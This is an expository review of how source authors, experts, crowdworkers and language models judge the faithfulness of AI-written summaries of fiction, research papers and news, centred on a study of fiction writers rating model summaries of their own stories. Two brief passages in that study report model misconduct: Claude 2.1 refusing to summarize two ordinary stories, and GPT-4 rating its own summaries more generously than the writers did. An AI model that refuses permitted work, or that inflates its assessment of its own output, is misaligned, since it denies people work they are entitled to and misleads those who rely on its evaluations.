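# Original authors as judges of AI summaries, and the errors other evaluators miss

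## What a faithful summary is, and what each kind of judge knows

Automatic summarization is the use of a computer program to shorten a document while keeping its important content. Large language models (LLMs), programs trained on huge amounts of text to generate more text, now do this for news reports, scientific papers and fiction. Their summaries usually read smoothly but can still get the source wrong. Four kinds of judge check for such mistakes: the person who wrote the source, a skilled reader who did not, a worker hired online, or another language model. They often disagree about the same summary, partly through carelessness, partly because they know different things, and partly because there is no settled answer to what they are judging.

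### Faithfulness and its neighbors

A summary is faithful if the source supports everything in it and nothing in it misrepresents the source, even if the source is wrong. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) reserves "faithfulness" for agreement with the source and "factuality" for agreement with the world, and treats "hallucination" as the opposite of faithfulness. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), a collection of summaries that automatic checkers disagree about, gives the example of a passage that states that water has a smell. A summary of that passage that calls water odorless is true but unfaithful.

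Researchers disagree about how to treat true information that a summary adds to its source. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) describe a model that added "2016" to a sentence about a London mayoral election. The date was correct, but the article never gave it, so it counts as unfaithful under the strict definition. They would allow such additions where they improve the summary. But when trained annotators marked up one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles for the study, more than 90% of the material from outside the articles was wrong.

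Faithfulness is only one of the qualities that people rate. *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) scored summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) used coverage, accuracy, coherence and abstraction. "Consistency" and "accuracy" both mean faithfulness. Coverage, or relevance, is whether the summary picked the important content, and coherence is whether it reads as a connected whole. A summary that leaves out a story's ending has poor coverage but may still be faithful. The distinction is less clear when an omission changes the meaning of what remains, for instance when a summary reports a result but drops the condition under which it held.

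Interpretation needs separate treatment because claims about theme are hard to check against any particular line. For that reason, Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues (2024) told annotators for *STORYSUMM*, a dataset built from short stories posted online, to ignore thematic commentary and check only events and details.

When people label a summary "faithful", they sometimes mean "mostly faithful". Under the usual rule, one unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful. If each sentence scores 1 or 0, the summary gets the minimum score, so a three-sentence summary with one error scores 0, although its average is 0.67. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) tested whether people follow this rule when they give a summary one overall label. Five language models scored individual sentences in four existing test collections, and the researchers compared the minimum and the average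 with the human label. On two collections, the human labels tracked the average more closely than the minimum, whichever model did the scoring. On the other two, this held for three of the five models. An annotator then reread some of the summaries that people had labeled faithful but all five models had faulted. Between 50% and 89% of the flagged sentences were unfaithful, depending on the collection, though each sample held only 10 to 28 sentences.

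### Contradicted and unsupported statements

A statement in a summary can be unfaithful because the source contradicts it or because the source gives no grounds for it. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) defines both cases in logical terms and adds a class for statements that only outside knowledge can confirm. Let D be the document, E knowledge of the world, and s a sentence of the summary.

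| Class | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicting | D implies that s is false | The article describes a fight as José Aldo's eighth title defense; the summary makes it Conor McGregor's |
| Fabricated | D implies neither s nor its opposite, and D and E together do not imply s | The article reports that five holes-in-one in a day equaled a record; the summary credits the record to one golfer's two |
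| Out-dependent | D alone does not imply s, but D and E together do | The article mentions a golfer wearing a green jacket; the summary has him winning the Masters Tournament |

The older terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" hallucination divide errors slightly differently. Maynez and colleagues call a hallucination intrinsic if it misuses material in the document and extrinsic if it adds material that isn't there. Their intrinsic cases include claims that the article neither supports nor contradicts, whereas Bao and colleagues use "intrinsic" only for contradictions.

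Showing that a claim has no support takes more work than showing a contradiction. A judge needs only one conflicting line for a contradiction, but has to check the whole source to show that support is missing, which is slow and easy to cut short. The out-dependent class is also sizable. Ding and colleagues report that about 9% of sentences were out-dependent, averaged over the models they tested, in a set of 2,044 summary sentences that two graduate students labeled. They report outright hallucinations in about 6% of sentences even for leading 2025 models such as GPT-5.

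### The four judges

The source author, who wrote the text being summarized, has read it more closely than anyone else and knows things that aren't in the text, such as the intended meaning of an ambiguous phrase. Authors are also fast. In *Reading Subtext* (Subbiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), fiction writers took about 5 to 10 minutes per story to rate summaries of their own stories, while the researchers took 60 to 90. Authors also have the most at stake, because a bad summary can hurt their reputation. They may resent a fair summary of a weak text, or believe that a point is in the text because it was so clear to them as they wrote.

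An outside expert is a skilled reader who did not write the source. The expert may be a specialist in the subject or a researcher trained to find errors in summaries, and one skill does not bring the other. Most of the eleven annotators for *FaithBench* specialized in hallucination detection, but a trial run on 30 samples showed that many of the sports passages depended on European sports terms they did not know. Outside experts also have to read the source from scratch, which takes time. Three of the researchers behind *STORYSUMM* needed about ten hours for 96 summaries of very short stories. Outside experts usually have no stake in how the source comes across, although researchers who label their own dataset have some stake in it proving difficult.

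A crowdworker is someone hired through an online platform to label data, usually with fluency in the language and a general education but no special knowledge of the text. The platform pays for completed tasks, which rewards speed. Fabbri and colleagues had five crowdworkers and three experts who had written about summarization score the outputs of 16 models on 100 news articles. They hired the crowdworkers through Amazon Mechanical Turk and paid them an average of $12 an hour. The two groups' average scores were almost uncorrelated. The crowdworkers agreed with one another slightly more than the experts did at first (0.49 against 0.41, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The experts reached 0.71 only after a second round in which they saw each other's scores and revisited the outliers. Agreement within a group of judges is therefore weak evidence that the group is right.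 The results depend heavily on the annotation protocol, the procedure by which researchers choose judges, instruct them and have them mark errors.

An LLM judge is a language model prompted to rate or check another model's output. It processes the source and summary together, up to a maximum length, and returns a verdict in seconds. Its training provides much general and technical knowledge, but no information about what an author privately had in mind. It has no financial or reputational stake in the result, but its scores can still be biased. In the study with fiction writers, GPT-4 gave 64% of its own summaries a perfect mark for faithfulness, while the writers gave one to 44%. It did not overrate the other models' faithfulness in the same way. This evidence is limited to one model, now old, and 25 summaries.

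### Three kinds of missed error

Each judge can have a blind spot, a kind of error that it reliably fails to notice. Which errors a judge can catch depends partly on what it takes to recognize them. Take this invented report by a physician:

> Forty patients took the drug and forty took a placebo. After six weeks, pain scores in the two groups did not differ significantly. We stopped the trial in March.

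Suppose a summary contains the sentence "Eighty patients took the drug," but only some of the study's eighty patients took it. A tired reader who remembers that there were eighty patients may miss the mistake. This is an overlooked error, one that any reader of the source recognizes once someone points it out. Subbiah and colleagues built STORYSUMM around errors of this sort, which several annotators can all miss.

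Suppose the summary reads "The drug has no effect on pain." Many careful readers would accept this as a paraphrase of the second sentence, but a statistician would not. "Did not differ significantly" means that the difference was too small to rule out chance, and a trial with forty patients in each group can easily miss a real benefit. A judge needs field knowledge to recognize this error and can't get it by rereading the report. Field knowledge can also show that an apparent error is correct, as with the green jacket, so a judge who lacks it will accept some wrong sentences and reject some correct ones.

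Finally, suppose the summary reads "The trial ended in March." The physician objects because the trial had only paused while the manufacturer replaced a faulty batch, and it started again in June. Nothing in the report reveals this, and "ended" is a natural way to read "stopped". This is an author-only error, meaning a distortion that can be recognized only with knowledge that the source author has and the text does not state. In the notation above, D and E together imply that the sentence is false only when combined with a third body of knowledge, the author's own.

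The three errors also differ in what evidence could settle a dispute about them. A reader could check the number of patients in the first sentence of the report and the meaning of "significantly" in a statistics textbook. The physician's word may be the only evidence about the pause in March, unless a trial log or an email survives.

### What the author meant but did not write

The sentence about March may not be an error. If the text alone defines faithfulness, what the author meant but did not write doesn't count. There would then be no author-only errors, and apparent ones would be the result of authors writing less clearly than they thought.

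*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) defines a standard of this kind. A statement s is attributable to a passage P if a "generic hearer" would affirm the sentence "According to P, s". In the basic version of the test, the hearer and the speaker communicate only by text and know nothing else about each other. This deliberately removes the author's special position. A generic hearer would surely affirm that, according to the report, the trial ended in March, so the physician's complaint has to be with the report.

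A good reason for drawing the line there is that no summarizer, human or machine, could have known about the pause, and it seems odd to fault one for not using information it never had. The argument against it is that people read summaries to learn what the author found or described, and someone who reads this one comes away with a false belief about the trial.

The text-only standard also relies on some knowledge from outside the text. Rashkin and colleagues discuss a passage that gives the running times of three films, and a summary that gives the length of the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy as 558 minutes. To accept the total, a reader must add the times, know that these three films make up the trilogy, and assume that all three figures refer to the theatrical versions. Rashkin and colleagues acknowledge that this background knowledge differs from person to person, and Ding and colleagues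 object that real annotators, with their different cultures and specialties, are not generic hearers. If the standard allows a golfer's knowledge, excluding the author's requires a further reason.

One possible difference is that other people can check the golfer's knowledge. Ding and colleagues required annotators who relied on outside knowledge to cite a reliable web page, and a private recollection would not meet that requirement. The rule is sensible for building a dataset, but it does not show that the physician is mistaken about what "stopped" meant. In practice the two positions disagree less often than this example suggests, because an author who objects to a summary can often point to a line in the paper that the summary gets wrong. The error then counts under any definition, and the author's contribution was to notice it.

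### Scalable oversight

The choice of judge matters beyond summarization because developers train AI systems partly on human judgments of their output. Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI systems on tasks whose results the supervisor cannot fully check unaided. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) recounts that Amodei and colleagues defined the problem in 2016 as using limited human oversight effectively in training. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) emphasizes systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the skills a task requires. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) addresses how to give accurate training supervision on tasks too complex for people to verify directly. Progress has so far come in limited settings, and *Comprehension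 Audits* finds no documented case of a leading AI company using such a protocol in production.

Summarization is a convenient place to study the problem because a patient enough reader can check most claims against the source, and because reading the source takes long enough that people want to avoid it. Bowman and colleagues put the time needed to read a 5,000-word story at 15 to 30 minutes, and created a hard oversight task by allowing only five. Wu and colleagues' labelers took more than 12 hours on average to read a book, and over an hour more to write a summary. The researchers avoided most of that work by having a model summarize short passages and then summarize the summaries, so that labelers could judge each step without reading the whole book.

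Experiments on oversight also need somebody who can tell whether the oversight worked. In a design called sandwiching, people who lack some of the necessary knowledge try to get reliable work out of a model, and experts grade the result only at the end. A source author is an attractive choice of expert because they are quick and unusually well informed. But the design assumes that the expert's verdict is correct. If some of an author's objections rest on things not stated in the text, the experiment will record oversight failures that no supervisor working from the text could have prevented.

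## The case for the author as judge

An author can usually recognize an invented claim in a summary without searching the whole source, as other judges must. If a summary says that a novelist's heroine visits a sister in Lisbon, and the book contains neither, the novelist knows at once. She will also notice when a summary gets an event right but the reason for it wrong, because she had to work out the reasons to write the book.

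The argument is stronger for fiction. Short stories leave much of what happens unstated, and careful readers can draw different conclusions from the same hints. An outside judge who has to pick one must guess what the writer meant, whereas the writer knows. She also has more authority over her material than the physician in the earlier example had over the drug trial, because a trial log could prove the physician wrong, but there is no outside record of whether two invented characters are in love. Some critics would say that a writer has no special authority over a story once it is finished. Even if they are right, her reading is useful because it points to lines that a stranger may have missed.

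Knowing what to look for may be a large part of an author's advantage. *Beneath the Surface* (2026), a study of how language models handle hidden meaning, had models interpret invented stories that allude to historical events. The allusions were in the stories regardless of the prompt, but accuracy tended to be highest, by a wide margin, when the prompt cast the model as a historian and asked for a historical interpretation. This result concerns models and may not carry over to human readers, though the paper also notes that information about a writer or the writer's intent affects how people interpret a text.

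### Nine writers and 25 unpublished stories

The main test of authors as judges is *Reading Subtext*, a 2024 study in which Subbiah and colleagues at Columbia University asked fiction writers to rate summaries of their own stories. The researchers found nine writers through creative-writing mailing lists, posts on X and direct emails. Eight had a writing degree and seven had published before. Each could submit up to five stories that had never appeared online, and the researchers paid $50 a story. Four writers submitted five stories each, which made up 20 of the 25 in the study, and the other five writers submitted one each. The stories averaged 4,327 tokens, or a little over 3,000 words.

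The stories had to be unpublished because a language model trained on much of the web has probably processed a famous story many times, along with reviews and study guides. If it then summarizes the story well, nobody can tell whether it interpreted the story or repeated what other people had written. Earlier researchers had tried to avoid this problem by buying newly released books, but people may already be discussing a new book online. A story that its writer has never shared avoids the problem, but almost nobody except the writer can judge a summary of it without reading the story first.

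The researchers asked three models to summarize each story: the November 2023 version of GPT-4, Claude 2.1, and Llama 2 70B, a smaller model that anyone could download. They requested a chronological summary of about 400 words with some analysis. GPT-4 and Claude could process a whole story at once. Llama could not for the 15 longer stories, so the researchers split these into as many as four pieces and had Llama summarize each piece, then condense the results. Claude refused to summarize two stories, one about a shooting and one involving sex and robbery, and the researchers left these out of its scores.

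The writers rated each summary from 1 to 4 on plot coverage, faithfulness, coherence and analysis. For faithfulness, a 4 meant that everything matched the story, a 3 that the summary was mostly accurate but unclear in places, a 2 that it misrepresented details, and a 1 that it included incorrect details. A summary earned the top mark for analysis if it touched on themes, feelings or interpretations that the writer had hoped to communicate. Any other judge could only infer what the writer had intended. The writers also ranked the three summaries of each story and could add comments of their own.

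In an optional second task, seven of the nine writers went through 69 of the 75 summaries (a total that includes Claude's two refusals), highlighted the words that were wrong, and labeled each error by type.

### What the writers found

The table gives the share of each model's summaries that received a 4.

| Model | Coverage | Faithfulness | Coherence | Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 56% | 44% | 60% | 56% |
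| Claude 2.1 | 39% | 30% | 59% | 43% |
| Llama 2 70B | 12% | 8% | 32% | 20% |

Faithfulness was the weakest quality for all three models. The writers judged 11 of GPT-4's 25 summaries fully faithful, 7 of Claude's 23 and 2 of Llama's 25. With samples this small, GPT-4's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to nearly two-thirds.

Subbiah and colleagues conclude that every model made faithfulness mistakes in more than half of its summaries. This counts any score short of perfect as a mistake, though a 3 may mean only that some details were unclear. The average scores allow a rough estimate of how many summaries scored below 3. GPT-4 averaged 3.12, so four to eight of its summaries must have received a 2 or a 1. The writers therefore found definite misrepresentation in 16% to 32% of GPT-4's summaries, well below the 56% that fell short of a perfect score. By the same arithmetic,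 at least 8 of Claude's 23 summaries and at least 15 of Llama's 25 scored 2 or lower.

In the highlighting task, the writers marked 104 faithfulness errors, 62 of them in Llama's summaries. The labels for these errors came from research on children's reading comprehension, which tests whether children can say what a character did or felt, why something happened, who someone is, and where and when the story takes place. Errors about actions and feelings also happened to total 62 of the 104.

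An earlier version of the paper sorted 20 sampled errors from each model by type. Nine of GPT-4's errors were about characters' feelings, compared with three of Llama's. Llama more often mixed up characters, probably because it had summarized the longer stories in pieces and lost track of who was who from one piece to the next. If better models mainly make errors about what characters feel, the author's advantage as a judge should grow as models improve, but 20 errors per model are too few to establish that pattern.

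Every model scored lower on stories with unreliable narrators, whose accounts the writer wants readers to doubt. Averaged over all four qualities, the drop was 0.17 points for GPT-4, 0.40 for Claude and 0.15 for Llama. However, there were only ten such stories, and the average combines faithfulness with the other three qualities. GPT-4 and Claude scored higher on stories told out of order than on stories told in sequence, although the researchers had also expected those told out of order to be harder to summarize.

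The comments suggest that the writers were doing more than defending their work. One said that a summary "did analysis that even I—the writer—hadn't done", and called it clever. Another was glad that a summary exposed weaknesses in the story, including minor characters who seemed flatter than intended. Others were blunt, and one complained that a summary had missed the story's fundamental thread. A writer who credits a reading she never intended is judging by a broader standard than "what I meant". This counts in favor of authors as judges, but it also makes their marks harder to interpret, because nobody recorded which standard a writer applied to which summary.

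### Whether a careful stranger could have caught the errors

One of the stories is about August, a woman who keeps thinking she sees a large, frightening creature out of the corner of her eye. An elderly neighbor asks her about "that dog of yours" and remarks on its size. August replies that she has no dog and concludes that the old woman's mind is failing. According to the summary, the neighbor mistakes August's nonexistent dog for her own.

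A stranger could catch this by comparing the two passages, since the neighbor plainly takes the dog to be August's. The more serious loss is the implication that August may not be imagining the creature, since the neighbor has apparently seen it too. The implication is never explicit, but a reader who remembers the creature will probably make the connection. The writer knows it is there, and is unlikely to skim past a scene she built to suggest it.

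Another error requires more skill to catch. A narrator describes himself as practical and logical, then explains that there are two kinds of people in the world, himself and his brother Jack. He says that he wants a "small, normal life". Later he meets a girl, decides that she is just like him, and adds that she loves traveling. GPT-4 wrote that the two share "a desire for a simple life". The only evidence for this is the narrator's word, and he has already shown in the opening that his descriptions of himself are unreliable. The one fact he gives about the girl, her love of travel, suggests the opposite. An experienced reader of fiction could work this out without asking the writer, but a quick reader might not, and someone who checks only whether the narrator made the statements would accept GPT-4's claim.

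Two other errors in the study concern a narrator's death at the summit and an attraction that a summary missed. A death is an event, so a stranger can check the ending for it, though this takes more care if the story only implies the death. Attraction is more open to dispute because it may show only in a gesture or a pause. The writer can be sure that leaving it out is an error, while a stranger might notice the omission and still not feel sure enough to call it one.

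Some evidence suggests that outsiders usually accept such errors once they see them. For the earlier version of the paper, three graduate students who had not written the stories looked at the 60 sampled errors, each shown next to the relevant part of the story. For at least 53 of the 60, two or more students agreed that it was an error and agreed on its type. Their overall agreement was moderate, at 0.51, where 0 is chance. In the terms used earlier, most of these were overlooked errors or errors that take skill to recognize, and the text was enough to confirm them.

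The result probably understates how often writers object for reasons that only they know. The instructions told the students that most of the items would be errors. The researchers also built the list by looking for passages that supported the writers' low scores and comments, so an objection that no passage supported was unlikely to be included. The examples in the paper have the same bias, since an error that only the writer could explain would make a poor illustration.

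In fiction especially, it is often unclear whether a summary contains an error or a different interpretation. *Is the Top Still Spinning?* (2025) re-examined the STORYSUMM summaries of amateur stories, and two of its researchers labeled each of the 568 sentences as objective or subjective. The subjective sentences overlapped substantially with those that annotators had already labeled unfaithful. None of the judges had written the stories. An author could have said definitively which reading she intended, while outsiders could only offer competing opinions, though whether others should be bound by her reading is a separate question.

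### Writers compared with language models

The researchers also tested whether a language model could have replaced the writers. They gave GPT-4 and Claude each story and summary and asked the same four questions in the same words. On average, Claude gave 85% of the summaries a 4 for faithfulness, while the writers gave 27% of them a 4. An average that high means Claude must have rated more than half of Llama's summaries fully correct, though the writers rated only 8% of them that way.

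Correlation measures whether two judges rank summaries in a similar order, even if one is more generous. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no relationship. On faithfulness, GPT-4's scores had a weak correlation of 0.37 with the writers' scores, accounting for about 14% of their variation. Claude's correlation was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from none, partly because it gave almost everything a 3 or a 4, leaving little variation to compare with the writers' scores. The highest correlation on any quality was GPT-4's 0.46 for coverage. Automatic metrics did no better, with correlations of 0.14 to 0.32 with the writers' average scores.

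Disagreement alone does not show who was right, and no third party rated the same summaries. The case against Claude's ratings is still fairly strong. The writers could point to specific wrong words, many of them in the Llama summaries that Claude had rated highly, and outsiders who looked at a sample of such errors mostly agreed with the writers. GPT-4's scores are harder to dismiss, because some of the gap could come from some writers rating more harshly than others.

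The questions also favored the writers. A model can only pretend to be the writer when it judges whether a summary conveys what "you hoped to communicate as the writer." The comparison tested only one simple way of using two models that are now old.

Both models did better when the researchers gave them an error and asked what type it was. Their labels agreed with the students' at 0.65 for GPT-4 and 0.53 for Claude, on the same kind of scale as before. The students were also given the errors to label, and they too did well. Finding the errors was the rarer skill in this study, and the writers did that.

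### Five to ten minutes

For 25 stories, the writers' 5 to 10 minutes per story add up to roughly two to four hours, and the researchers' 60 to 90 minutes add up to 25 to 37 hours. Most of the difference is reading time, so an author saves time only on her own text. A project that needs judgments on a thousand stories therefore has to find the people who wrote them. At $50 a story, the ratings cost $1,250 in total.

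The speed also raises a doubt about how thorough the writers were. The three summaries of a story averaged about 1,370 words in total, which takes five or six minutes to read at an ordinary 250 words a minute. The fastest writers can't have had much time to check anything against the story, so their ratings must have rested largely on memory. Authors are attractive as judges because they remember their stories, but a writer may forget a detail, or remember one from a draft that she later changed.

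The highlighting task suggests that the fiction writers missed some errors when scoring. Summaries they had given a 4 for faithfulness still averaged 0.89 marked errors. Zhang and colleagues found that people often label a summary faithful when only most of it is, perhaps because checking every sentence is hard work and they fall back on a general impression. In their four collections, five language models unanimously faulted at least one sentence in between 2% and 40% of the summaries that people had passed. None of those collections used source authors as judges, but the fiction writers seem to have done something similar, since asking them to highlight the wrong words revealed errors that their scores did not.

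### One judge per story

The weakest point of the design is that each story had only one judge. Agreement between judges is the usual check on whether a rating reflects the summary or the rater, but it can't be calculated with one writer per story. A low score could therefore mean a bad summary or a strict writer. Since four writers account for 80% of the stories, one strict writer among them could shift every percentage in the table.

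Comparisons between the models are more reliable than the percentages. Each writer rated all three models on the same stories, so a strict writer would have marked all of them down. Llama scored lower on all four qualities, and the differences were statistically significant. The difference between GPT-4 and Claude was not significant, and the writers preferred each to the other equally often.

The study also had no outsiders rate the same summaries independently. The researchers read all the stories and summaries in full, but only to document the writers' complaints, and the graduate students saw only errors already on the list. Nobody looked for errors the writers had missed, or counted how many of the writers' objections a careful outsider would have raised unprompted. The results therefore show that authors find many errors quickly, but not that they find more than a patient outsider would.

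Other researchers can't easily fill this gap. The stories were unpublished, which kept them out of the models' training data, and the consent form promised that they would stay unpublished, apart from short excerpts that the writers approved. It also promised that Subbiah and colleagues would delete their copies when the study ended. They released the writers' responses and the list of errors, but without the stories nobody else can judge the summaries against them.

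### Newer models

No published study appears to have repeated the experiment with fiction writers and models from 2025 or 2026. *Reading Subtext* won a best paper award in 2025 from the journal that published it, and people still cite its results as if they described current systems. In an article for Columbia's engineering school, *Can AI Understand Literature?*, Young (2026) quotes the lead researcher as saying that even the best model is "essentially a coin flip" for a reliable analysis of a given story. That fits the 56% of GPT-4's summaries that earned top marks for analysis, but the researchers generated those summaries between December 2023 and January 2024. The article also lists nonlinear plots among the models' consistent difficulties, but GPT-4 and Claude scored higher on stories with such plots.

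Later research has examined parts of the question using other judges. *Classifying Unreliable Narrators with Large Language Models* (2025) tested six models on expert-labeled first-person accounts from four kinds of text, some fictional and some everyday. The researchers found the task very difficult for the models, even after training them on labeled examples. This supports the writers' complaints about unreliable narrators and suggests the problem persisted after the models of 2023. But the labels came from outside experts, who evidently could identify unreliable narrators without having written them.

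*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Three crowdworkers rated each summary on a five-point scale without knowing whether a person or a model had written it. Across five datasets, summaries by people scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher than the models' on informativeness and faithfulness, while GPT-5.4 and Claude scored higher than people on coherence. In the crowdworkers' judgment, then, newer models still had room to improve on faithfulness. But average ratings don't show what share of summaries were fully faithful, so they can't be compared directly with the 44% for GPT-4.

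A case study in the same paper comes closest to a newer test with source authors. Liu and colleagues had the five models they were testing write abstracts of their own paper, then listed the errors they found. The paper was not yet public, so it could not have been in any model's training data.

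## Researchers and newsrooms checking AI summaries of their own work

Liu and colleagues knew that language models had written the abstracts of their paper when they listed the errors in them. Knowing this can make a judge stricter, either because she expects mistakes or dislikes a machine's version of her work. Two studies of factual writing tried to avoid this problem by not telling authors where the summaries came from.

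Researchers also have less of an advantage over other evaluators than fiction writers do, because a patient outsider can check most claims about a study against its methods section.

### Five papers on environmental health

Anderson, Kanneganti and colleagues (2023), in *Generative AI as a Tool for Environmental Health Research Translation*, had ChatGPT summarize five published papers by colleagues and collaborators at the University of Louisville. For each paper, they requested a 500-word summary of the findings, a summary at an eighth-grade reading level, the most important finding, and the real-world impacts. One author of each paper then rated all four texts. The researchers told these authors that "summaries were written about their work" and did not mention AI.

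The ratings averaged 3.9 on a scale from 1 (poor) to 5 (good). Averages ranged from 3.4 for the 500-word summaries to 4.1 for the statements of the most important finding. The authors considered the three shorter or simpler kinds of text acceptable for the public.

Some of the texts nevertheless contained errors. One stated that measures of wellbeing were associated with cardiovascular disease, when the study was about the risk of cardiovascular disease. People can be at high risk without being ill, so the summary changed what the study had found. Another mentioned survey questions about pollution and greenery around people's homes, but the study included no such questions.

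A reader without public health training might see the word "risk" in the paper and still not realize that dropping it changes the claim. The invented questions are easier to understand, but only someone who already knew the survey could rule them out without searching the paper.

Anderson and colleagues don't specify who found these errors. The raters could add written comments, so they probably found at least some of the errors. But one of the researchers appears to be a coauthor of the wellbeing paper and may have noticed the mistake in its summary. If so, a source author still caught it, but he knew that ChatGPT had written the summary.

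Five raters from the researchers' own professional circle are too few to establish how good ChatGPT's summaries were in general, and each paper had only one rater, as each story did in *Reading Subtext*. Anderson and colleagues recommend authors as judges of accuracy but doubt that they are the best judges of everything else. Two raters complained that the language was still too technical for a general audience, but the researchers suggest asking community members as well.

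### Podcasts about ten nursing papers

Philip Moons, a nursing professor at KU Leuven in Belgium, ran a similar study using audio. According to the European Society of Cardiology (2025), Moons and his colleagues chose ten papers of different types from the *European Journal of Cardiovascular Nursing*. They used Google's NotebookLM, an AI research assistant, to turn each into a podcast in which artificial hosts discuss the findings. The papers' authors listened without knowing that AI had made the podcasts, then answered a questionnaire and gave a 30-minute interview.

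Most authors found the podcasts reliable. Some reported inaccuracies, missing context and misused medical terms, and the authors recommended checking the podcasts carefully before release. Some also objected to hype, such as the words "amazing" and "groundbreaking". This counts in the authors' favor as judges, because the exaggeration flattered their own work and they could easily have let it pass. Hype can make a summary unfaithful even when every number in it is correct, because it overstates how strong the findings are.

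The researchers asked the ten authors whether they would be surprised to learn that AI had made the podcast. Five said yes, including one who had done research on AI. The society's announcement describes this as half of the authors thinking that the hosts were human, but the question itself gave a strong hint that AI was involved. The five who answered "no" may have suspected it from the start, in which case the attempt to keep the authors unaware failed for half the sample.

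The authors also had a reason to be polite, because Moons is editor-in-chief of the journal that published their papers. The announcement doesn't include the number of errors per podcast, so readers can't calculate an error rate from it.

### One-sentence summaries of 64 papers

An older study, *TLDR* (Cachola, Lo and colleagues, 2020), asked more authors a narrower question. The researchers trained models to summarize a computer science paper in a single sentence of about 20 words. Checking such a sentence requires a good understanding of the paper, so they emailed the papers' first or second authors instead of having other judges read the papers. Twenty-nine authors replied and scored sentences about 64 of their papers as 1 (false or misleading), 2 (partially accurate) or 3 (mostly correct).

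Two models each wrote one sentence per paper, and both averaged 2.5. The authors scored the two sentences equally for 42 papers, preferred one model's for 12 and the other's for 10. An average of 2.5 means that roughly a quarter to a half of the sentences fell short of "mostly correct", depending on how many scored 1 and how many scored 2. Some sentences with the top score may also have contained a small error, because "mostly correct" allows for one. Both models are very old, and they worked only from each paper's abstract, introduction and conclusion.

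Cachola and colleagues had the authors score each sentence's correctness regardless of how much it left out. This was sensible because authors and other experts disagree about what a summary should include. For 76 papers, the researchers compared one-sentence summaries by the authors with ones that students had adapted from peer reviews. The authors mentioned the value of the work, for example by calling it novel, in 24% of their sentences, compared with 8% of those based on reviews. They also mentioned results more often (29% against 17%), while the sentences based on reviews more often described details of the method. An author who rates completeness may therefore mark down an error-free summary that another expert would prefer.

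### Errors that authors found on publishers' websites

Publishers have also added AI-generated text to papers' web pages without asking the authors to check it. In March 2025 Madison Williams-Hoffman, a doctoral student, found AI-generated questions and answers below the abstract of her first paper as lead author. Times Higher Education's *AI summary ‘trashed author’s work’ and took weeks to be corrected* (2025) describes what followed.

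The paper was about radioactive particles left by British atomic bomb tests in the 1950s on islands off Western Australia. Williams-Hoffman's team had collected 11 samples from the seabed. They divided ten into 50 batches and used the eleventh as a control, for a total of 51 measurements. The AI-generated text gave the number as three, apparently because the model had confused the study with earlier research the paper cited. Three measurements could not have supported the paper's conclusions, and Williams-Hoffman said she would "toss" a paper in her field that had analyzed only three samples.

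Getting the error corrected took several weeks and many messages. The publisher, Elsevier, later removed the whole section, again without telling her. Elsevier described the feature as a short test and pointed out that it had labeled the text as AI-generated and provided links so users could check it.

Anyone could have confirmed this error by reading the methods section, but a specialist who believed the number might have dismissed the paper before reading that far. Links to the source are little help when the error discourages readers from following them. A colleague of Williams-Hoffman's found similar mistakes in an AI summary of one of his own papers, on bushfires, and the journal's editorial department never answered him.

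In December 2025 the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) added AI summaries to the pages of papers in its Digital Library. The pages showed the summary first, and readers had to select a tab to see the authors' abstract. A social media user, wilbowma, urged ACM authors to check the summaries of their own papers and report mistakes through the site's feedback button. The user reported "subtle inaccuracies" in all of the "several" summaries they had checked, and warned that these could easily mislead even experts familiar with the work. But the user gave no examples in the post and did not specify whether they had written the papers.

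ACM soon went back to showing abstracts first. It kept the summaries but clearly labeled them as AI-generated and added the date the model produced them. Nelson (2026), a member of the library's board, recounts these changes in *If LLMs can write abstracts, what's our job?* and says the board had no warning that summaries would replace abstracts as the default. He had suggested letting people, possibly only logged-in authors, edit the summaries. That would not help with the many older papers whose authors ACM can no longer reach.

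Nelson, who thinks authors object partly because the summaries compete with their own abstracts, acknowledges that the complaints he saw are anecdotal. People who feel neutral or mildly positive about a summary rarely post about it. Heckel (2026), in *SciSummary Partners with ACM to Bring AI Summarization to 300,000+ Research Papers*, announced in March 2026 that ACM had chosen SciSummary as its default provider of summaries and that the company was processing more than 300,000 papers. We can learn almost nothing about how common errors are from a few complaints about a collection that large. The lack of complaints about the other papers doesn't show that their summaries are accurate either, since many authors have probably never looked. ACM could estimate the error rate by choosing papers at random and asking their authors to check the summaries.

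Selection may explain much of the difference between these complaints and the studies by Anderson and Moons. People who complain publicly have already found something wrong, whereas the authors in the two studies judged whatever the researchers sent them. Those authors were fairly generous overall, even though the texts contained specific errors, so a rating of about 4 out of 5 does not guarantee that a summary is faithful. It is unclear whether they would have been harsher if they had known about the AI, because neither study included a comparison group of authors who were told.

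### Journalists checking answers based on their employers' news

News organizations have run much larger checks, and some have also had to correct AI summaries they had published. Bloomberg News began adding AI summaries to its articles in January 2025. It later had to attach disclaimers to several articles because the summaries were wrong, according to Communications of the ACM's *Bloomberg’s Use of AI Summaries for Articles Leads to Numerous Corrections*.

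In February 2025 the BBC published a test of ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini, and Perplexity. Owen (2025) reported that the BBC gave the four AI assistants access to its website and asked them questions about the news, and that BBC journalists with expertise in each topic reviewed the answers. They found significant problems in 51% of 362 answers.

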